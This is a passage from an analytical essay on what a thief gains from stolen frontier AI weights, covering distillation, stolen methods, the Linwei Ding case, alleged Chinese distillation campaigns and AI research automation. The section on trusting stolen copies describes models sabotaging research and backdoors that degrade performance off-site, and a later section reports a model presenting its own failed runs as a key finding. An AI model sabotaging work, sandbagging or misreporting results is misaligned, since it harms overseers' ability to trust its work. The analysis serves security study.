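The thief can also train the model much further, on new text or with more reinforcement learning. Another developer's finished weights clearly work as a starting point, since Western companies already build on Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes this practice. With enough good practice tasks, the thief could probably make the model more capable than it was when stolen.

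However, the tasks have to be hard enough to teach the model something. The victim has already trained it on the victim's best tasks, and a follower's tasks may be too easy because they were designed for a weaker model. The thief is also largely stuck with the stolen architecture. A bigger or differently designed model mostly means starting pre-training again, with the thief's own methods, data and chips. It is hard to say how far further training could go before the thief needs such a model, because companies that build on open weights start from models behind the frontier, while this thief would start at the frontier.

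The third option is distillation, in which the stolen model acts as a teacher for the thief's own model, the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In one, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, which works even for someone who can only buy access. In the other, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which normally requires the weights. In its standard form, training for the second kind minimises this quantity at each step:

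loss = − Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 70%, "so" 25% and "but" 5%, and then writes "therefore". Someone who sees only the text has to treat "therefore" as 100% and the other two as zero. Someone with the weights can train the student on all three probabilities, so the student learns more from the same sentence. This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, but the thief's own model may divide it differently.

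The holder also sees all of the model's written reasoning, which some developers hide from customers. This could be the most useful part. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable ability to distill, because it is the most expensive to build and the one where American developers have the clearest lead. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that a distilled model reasoned more flexibly than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. For example, it was more likely to try a problem from several angles.

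Developers already use other companies' weights this way when it is legal. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, which pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it with text from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. A thief could do the same with a much stronger model.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, so it works less well as the student approaches the teacher's level. The thief can use it to bring their own models up to roughly the level of the stolen one and to produce smaller versions that are cheaper to run. To go further, they need methods for making a model better than any teacher they have.

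### Why methods are harder to guard

Those methods are the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which range from ways of cleaning data to tricks for running models cheaply. A thief can use copied weights at once, but a good method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have made each of their later language models much more useful.

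The study also estimates that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At this rate, a developer whose methods are 16 months old needs four times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model. Stealing the leader's methods would cut the compute that developer needs by three quarters.

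This probably overstates what a theft would save. Researchers published many of the advances of those years, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models, so a thief could use them without stealing anything. The theft saves only what the victim has kept secret and the thief hasn't discovered independently. The figures also end in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the rate today.

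Insights are harder to protect than weights because a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. For the RAND study, 20 experts helped to assess 44 ways of stealing insights. They worried most about human contact, which includes bribery and employees saying too much at a conference. A valuable insight can also be very short. Participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI developers from states, also warned that a secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

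*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, compares stealing two terabytes of weights with stealing about one kilobyte of secrets a month. That kilobyte, fewer than 200 words, represents a tenth of the ten most useful kilobytes a developer produces in a month. Dean calls the difference about a million-fold, but by these figures it is two billion-fold. At a limit of one megabyte a second, the weights would take 23 days to transfer out and the secrets a thousandth of a second. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are rough numbers from April 2025, but even if they are far off, limiting how fast data can leave does almost nothing to protect methods.

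Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights are whole training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, which are much harder to steal than a short secret. Short secrets are most useful to a close follower who already has a similar system and needs to know what to change.

### The Linwei Ding case

A file of weights doesn't include the plans for the chips and software used to train the model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took plans of this kind when he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips, the way the chips communicate and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer.

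Ding also founded Zhisuan, a Chinese startup that proposed to train large AI models, and received seed funding for it from a Beijing investment firm. Prosecutors said company documents described plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, but carrying out those plans would still have taken a lot of work.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department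 later imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

So this is poor evidence of state espionage. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes it more worrying as evidence about security, since even a feeble effort got hundreds of files out over a year.

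Documents are also worth much less without people who can use them. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. That was a sales pitch, but it would have made little sense if the files had been enough. Engineers learn a lot from failed training runs, and much of it is never written down. It is hard for a follower to hire these engineers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living, and suggests that this is part of why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A close follower already has good researchers, so it has more of this know-how than a criminal group or a state with no AI industry.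 A stolen model that can do research might supply some of the rest.

### What repeated access to outputs achieves

Distillation campaigns against American companies show how far a follower can get without stealing the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* identified the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind the fake accounts that had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

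In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their security advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional bans through a grey market of resellers called transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. According to the advisory, the extraction shortened their development times considerably and cut their training costs.

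A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones. Anthropic also describes distillation as legitimate when developers apply it to their own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

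At least one detail of the advisory looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5's release would still fall outside the period they give. This doesn't undermine the general charge, since Anthropic had made a similar one from its own records, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

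There is more disagreement about how much distillation helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it improved their models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect. On this view, text from a frontier model is a very good way to get a new model started on reasoning, but Chinese developers would not slow down massively without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes distillation as mainly a shortcut for independent companies that lack good data, since developers inside large technology groups can draw on the rest of the business. Alibaba is one of those groups, so the later accusation against it fits this explanation less well.

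Chinese models have stayed an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and for much of that time their developers were allegedly distilling American models. So repeated access to outputs seems compatible with following closely, but it has not been enough to catch up. It is plausible that these developers can't get ahead by distillation alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, makes a stronger claim, quoted by Chan, that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". This is too strong, because the same companies also do their own research.

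### One copy or a continuing supply

A stolen copy is more useful for training another model than an account with access to the same model, because the thief gets the full probabilities and the full reasoning, and can generate as much text as their chips allow. At RAND's 2024 price for inference, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would cost under $160,000. With long reasoning that brought each exchange to 20,000 tokens, the cost would be under $1.6 million. Newer models may cost more per token, but a thief with the weights could probably generate as many exchanges as Anthropic described for a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

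The victim's countermeasures against distillation also don't affect a thief who runs the stolen model on their own machines. The agencies advise American developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, so that distillers get worse training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as such methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

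A thief with one stolen copy lacks the new teacher model that a distiller gets every few months. According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Someone who had stolen GPT-4o's weights and had no access to other models would still have been learning from GPT-4o. The copy loses most of its value as a general teacher when the thief's own models catch up with it, which is about when the window of advantage closes. A thief who is three months behind the public frontier and steals a model four months ahead of it would get six months of good teaching, after a month of integration.

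Stolen methods go out of date as well. If methods kept improving at the 2012–2023 rate, a thief who took all of the leader's methods once and made no improvements of its own would need about 2.8 times the leader's compute a year later to match its models. A close follower would make some improvements, so it would fall behind more slowly.

An intruder who stays inside the victim's network doesn't have this problem. Banerjee remarks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. An intruder who still has access could also copy each new model as it finishes training, along with the code that produced it and the messages in which engineers discuss what went wrong. When a developer discovers a theft, finding out whether the intruder still has access is therefore at least as urgent as finding out which model was stolen.

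## What changes if the stolen model can do AI research?

A thief who has lost access to the victim's network has to make any further progress alone. If the stolen model can do AI research, it can take over much of that work.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument most clearly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for China. He worried most about the theft of a model that can do an AI researcher's job, just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He argued that China could immediately use such a model to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and that any American lead would vanish.

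For this to happen, the stolen model has to do the work of most of the researchers the thief lacks, because a country that is far behind has few good ones. The model also has to do research quickly, and the thief needs enough chips to run both the copies of the model and their experiments.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a thief who merely used the copy could hardly gain that much. The estimate makes more sense if the thief uses the model for research, or if leads grow much longer than they are now.

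### The research multiplier

Banerjee's example of a fivefold speed-up is a more modest version of the argument, in which the thief inherits the model's research multiplier.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) define this multiplier in the scenario *AI 2027*. A company has a multiplier of 1.5 if it makes as much progress on AI methods in one week with AI as it would in one and a half weeks without. Those weeks include time spent waiting for experiments, so a model that writes code ten times faster than a person may give the company a multiplier far below ten.

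Suppose a follower needs 12 months of purely human research to reach the leader's current methods. With an open-weight model that multiplies its research speed by 1.5, it needs eight months. With a stolen model that multiplies its speed by five, it needs 2.4 months, so the theft saves more than five months. But if the follower's own model already multiplies its speed by four, it needs only three months without the theft, and stealing the model saves less than three weeks.

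The thief's gain depends on the ratio between the stolen model's multiplier and that of the thief's own models. In *AI 2027*, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing a model with a multiplier of 1.5. That is right only if China's own models give it almost no help. If they already gave it a multiplier of 1.2, the theft would raise its research speed by 25%.

The multiplier also applies only to methods, which account for about half of AI progress according to the scenario. The other half comes from more compute. If we simply add the two halves, a fivefold multiplier makes overall progress three times as fast.

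A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limits on what better methods can achieve. If human researchers would have reached those limits in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

### From the stolen copy to its successor

The thief first runs many copies of the stolen model. Some read the thief's training code and published research and propose changes, such as a different way of choosing training examples. Others write the code for each change and train small models with and without it. They drop the changes that make no difference and test the promising ones on larger models, because some changes help only small models.

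The thief then combines the changes that worked and trains a successor, either from the stolen model or from scratch. If the successor is better at research, or does the same research with less compute, the thief replaces the old copies with it on the same chips. The next round of research then starts with better copies or more of them.

That staff could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated that one leading developer could run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers, if the models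 are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

Both figures are for a developer with frontier-scale hardware, which a thief may not have. The copies may also be slow. Eth and Davidson point out that the first models able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. If so, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

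Extra copies also help less and less, since they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. In the model behind Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, and having each researcher think 30 times faster makes it only 5.5 times as fast. Forethought, a research organisation, also published Eth and Davidson's paper.

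Training the successor takes time too. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more. The thief could avoid some of this wait by improving the stolen model through post-training or improving the software around it. Later runs could also get shorter as methods improve. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the whole series takes at most 20 months, however many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months.

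### Which missing parts the copies can rebuild

Code is probably the easiest part to rebuild, because the copies can run it to check whether it works. AI already writes most of the code at AI companies, according to Chan and colleagues.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking an idea can take an expensive training run. This limitation matters less to the thief, because the stolen file already reveals the victim's architecture. The thief still has to rediscover the training recipe, though the stolen model shows how good the result can be.

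The copies can also replace some of the missing data, including practice tasks that the thief didn't get. Distillation alone can't take a student model much beyond its teacher, but a model can improve on itself by attempting many problems and training on the attempts that pass an automatic check. The stolen model could write both the problems and the checks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could become a loop in which a model trains on data it has generated and gets better at generating more.

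This works best in areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Chan and colleagues think AI research is also a good fit, since AI can make a change and quickly measure whether it speeds up progress. Biology is harder because many answers require laboratory experiments. A thief could therefore build a successor that is much better than the stolen model at research and programming, but only slightly better at biology.

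The most important thing a distant follower lacks is skilled researchers. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems "without needing to build up a talented workforce of human researchers". If the stolen model couldn't do AI research, the thief would still need to find those researchers.

The copies might design better chips, but they can't make them, and Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically take years to reach data centres. The shortage also affects the other parts, since every failed experiment the copies repeat uses computing the thief could have spent on something new.

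### When progress speeds itself up

A thief can use a stolen model to keep improving AI without the pace of improvement speeding up. Each improvement gives the thief more research capacity, but later improvements take more work because the easiest ones come first. Eth and Davidson's paper sets out a condition for which effect is stronger.

Their definition of software covers methods, data, the tools around a model and everything else except hardware. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies on the same chips. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

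In a simple example, each copy of the stolen model writes one research paper a month. After enough papers, the copies become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many of them.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
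| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates only in the second, because the number of copies grows faster than the number of papers they need to write. If we ignore the work that copies duplicate, the general rule is:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

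With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With r at three, it takes 37% less time.

Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. The estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought raised this to 4 because better training also makes models more capable, and because the figure leaves out post-training. It then lowered the estimate to 1.7 because the chips stay fixed in this scenario, and finally to 1.2 because improvements will probably be harder to find by the time AI can do all of the research.

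These adjustments matter more than the original measurement. One of them, based on small experiments and studies of human productivity, doubles r to account for greater capability. Without it, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Without the reductions for fixed chips, r would be about 2.8. It is therefore hard to put much weight on 1.2 being slightly above one.

Forethought also assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by a factor of two to 32, with a median of eight. It concluded that more than three years of AI progress had about a 60% chance of fitting into one year, and more than ten years had about a 20% chance. Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance of an explosion with fixed hardware.

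Later work has not settled the question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes between AI taking over more research tasks and AI becoming more efficient, meaning it gets more research out of each chip. Progress keeps accelerating only if the return on each is above one. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

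A thief could still gain a lot even if progress slows down. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which is roughly the recent pace of progress from software and hardware combined. A follower could achieve this without new chips if it already had enough of them and a model that could do all of the research. Such a year could matter a great deal to a country that is far behind, although its effect on the leader's advantage also depends on how fast the leader is moving.

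### Tools and data left behind

A developer's multiplier depends on more than the weights, because its copies of the model also use internal tools, well-organised code and records of earlier experiments. Chan and colleagues give AI companies' "unmatched data" on their own workflows as one reason to expect AI research to be automated early. A thief who takes only the weights does not get these tools, code or data.

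If a model has a multiplier of five for its developer but only three for the thief, the 12 months of human research in the earlier example take the thief 4 months instead of 2.4. That delay matters, but the thief still catches up much faster than with a multiplier of 1.5.

The loss should also shrink with time. Developers sell models that work on customers' code, which the models have never seen, so the models' skill can't depend entirely on familiar surroundings. The copies can also help build the missing tools. A close follower may need only a few weeks to adapt the tools it already has. A distant follower has to build more of them and won't have many engineers who know what a good research system looks like.

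### Can the thief trust the copies?

The thief would be handing much of its research to a model that someone else trained. Clymer and colleagues describe how a model with harmful goals could sabotage research by inserting bugs into code, falsifying the results of safety experiments, or hiding dangerous knowledge and goals in the training data it writes. Its successors might then inherit those goals.

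Banerjee suggests that a developer could prepare for theft by training a model to respond to a secret phrase, which would let the developer recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. A similar technique might make the model do worse research outside the developer's own data centres. It is unclear how well this would work, but a thief could not easily rule out such training by inspecting the weights.

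Still, the thief can check much of the copies' work. If they propose a change to make training cheaper, the thief can test it and measure the cost. The thief would quickly notice crude sabotage, but a small bias in thousands of training examples would be much harder to find.

The thief could also use some of its computing power to check what the copies do. In Forethought's model, halving the number of researchers slows progress by only about 19%, so the checking would not slow the research much. Ideally, a different model would do the checking, since copies of the stolen one could share the same flaw, but the thief's other models may be too weak to catch a subtle trick.

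Distrust therefore seems more likely to slow a thief than stop one. The victim has similar worries about its own models, although it knows how it trained them. A state that thinks it is in a race may also accept the risk. Aschenbrenner expected that China might skip all the safety precautions a responsible American project would take.

### If the model can do only part of the work

A model that does most AI research tasks may still help the thief much less than one that does all of them, because the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by only 45%, and even if that process needed no compute, the total would fall by only half. They expect this to produce temporary spurts of progress, which end when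 the part that AI can't improve uses most of the compute.

They also estimate that AI's help is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. That would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model ability to make research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. A thief who stole a model with that effect could do research faster, but progress probably wouldn't keep accelerating on its own.

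When AI can do only part of the work, the thief's own researchers still matter. Tadepalli's model gives the most research a developer could do with unlimited AI labour:

maximum research = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

Here L is the number of human researchers and a is the share of tasks that AI can do. The last term, s, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets s at 0.61.

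Suppose the thief has 100 researchers and the victim has 1,000. If AI can do half of the tasks, the thief can do at most the work of about 590 people, which is less than the victim could do without AI. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the thief's limit rises to about 6,200. Until AI can do every task, the victim's limit is ten times higher than the thief's, because the victim has ten times as many people for the tasks that AI can't do. Once AI can do them all, the number of researchers no longer matters, and the limit comes from chips.

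Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, which could do little AI research, with a model that can do all of it. Between these extremes, stolen weights gradually become more valuable for research. A model that can do half of the work is useful mainly to a close follower, who has good researchers for the other half. As the model's share of the work rises, a thief can be further behind and still gain a lot.

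## How much AI research can current models do?

In late 2026, frontier models write most of the code at Anthropic and finish many research tasks at OpenAI without help. People still choose most of the questions and correct much of the models' work. The models' share of the research is hard to state more exactly because the published measurements are of different things, and most come from the companies that make the models.

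### Code written and work led

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a July review of such evidence, METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview caused an eightfold increase in the lines of code staff added to the company's software. METR warns that research productivity is hard to estimate from the amount of code, because a model may use more lines than a person for the same job, and engineers ask it for charts and small tools they would never have bothered to write by hand.

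Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. This is one of three measures Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

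This measure is better than counting lines because it weights each task by the time a person would spend on it. However, some of the ratings come from Claude, which may overrate its own contribution. A constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but newer versions of Claude might rate more generously than older ones.

### Success on delegated tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%,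 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

OpenAI published newer figures in November. The Rundown AI reports that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may explain only part of the increase, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

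Agents' success varies widely by task, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models). A thief needs this software to run many copies of a stolen model.

A research project also consists of many tasks, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up all the others. If a project needs three tasks of two to four hours each, and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, it completes all three about 10% of the time. It can retry a failed task, but only if a person or an automatic check detects the failure.

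At OpenAI, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

### Research judgement

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

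The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a mistake would be especially harmful to a thief who hopes to leave research to the copies, because the copies would build on a false result.

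In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of test scores. So a general index can miss a large difference in usefulness for research. But Epoch AI studies the AI industry rather than training frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to the work a thief would want done.

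Models' judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People may choose worst at difficult points, so the same score on ordinary decisions would be stronger evidence of good judgement.

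OpenAI's researchers gave a similar impression in interviews for the November report. They complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pre-training. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their edge in ideas.

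### Agents against people on one problem

METR compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use training methods similar to those for frontier models, at a far smaller scale, and at least one method from the contest has since spread widely. They had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two contestants and estimated that each further 1% reduction took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

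METR then gave agents the same problem and more than $10,000 to spend, including on experiments. It looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people would have achieved more for the same money. This ranged from zero to $3,000 across the six runs. At the upper end, an agent could match people for about the first 1.2% of improvement, or one second of training time.

The older models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR still concluded that agents working alone would not dramatically affect progress in this contest. The test is from July, so it excludes models released in the autumn, and it does not measure what people and agents achieve together.

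Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and a better one would cost much less. But the agents' output clearly depended on hardware as well as on their ability.

### From a share of the work to a gain in speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other 20%. The first part now takes eight days and the second still takes 20, so the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

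The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

Here a is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes.

In the example, a is a share of all the work, whereas Anthropic's 80% was a share of the code. Researchers also read, plan, discuss results and wait for experiments. Suppose that writing code is half of the work and AI does 80% of it. Then a is only 40%, and someone may still have to check what the model wrote:

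| What AI does ten times faster | Days for a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all the work | 28 | 3.6 |
| 80% of the coding, if coding is half of the work | 64 | 1.6 |
| The same, if checking the code takes a fifth as long as writing it by hand did | 72 | 1.4 |

The rule can also give too low a figure, because it assumes people do the same work as before. When code takes less effort to write, they can try ideas they would once have skipped. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company also had more compute by then. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. It thinks compute may become a tighter limit as well.

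Anthropic's 26% is closer to what the rule requires, since it covers research and development as a whole. If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with tasks that people still lead.

### Estimates of the whole research multiplier

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised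 if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement was how fast scores rose on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, they had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

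This is the pace of all progress, including gains from more compute, whereas the research multiplier covers only methods. As a rough conversion, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If methods produce half of all progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and AI speeds up only that half, the research multiplier is about 2.4. The ends of METR's confidence interval give multipliers of 1.8 and 3.9. The true multiplier may be a little higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

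Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. There was also no comparison group working without AI. The index measures well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on vaguer ones.

Pre-training loss does not rely on such tests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. That makes it useful for tracking pre-training, but it misses the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it could not replace METR's estimate.

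Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

Surveys of staff give a wider range. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and around twofold from METR's own research. Neither report gives much reason to trust these numbers. METR had earlier found that programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and the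 framing of its questions.

OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer is compatible with METR's estimate.

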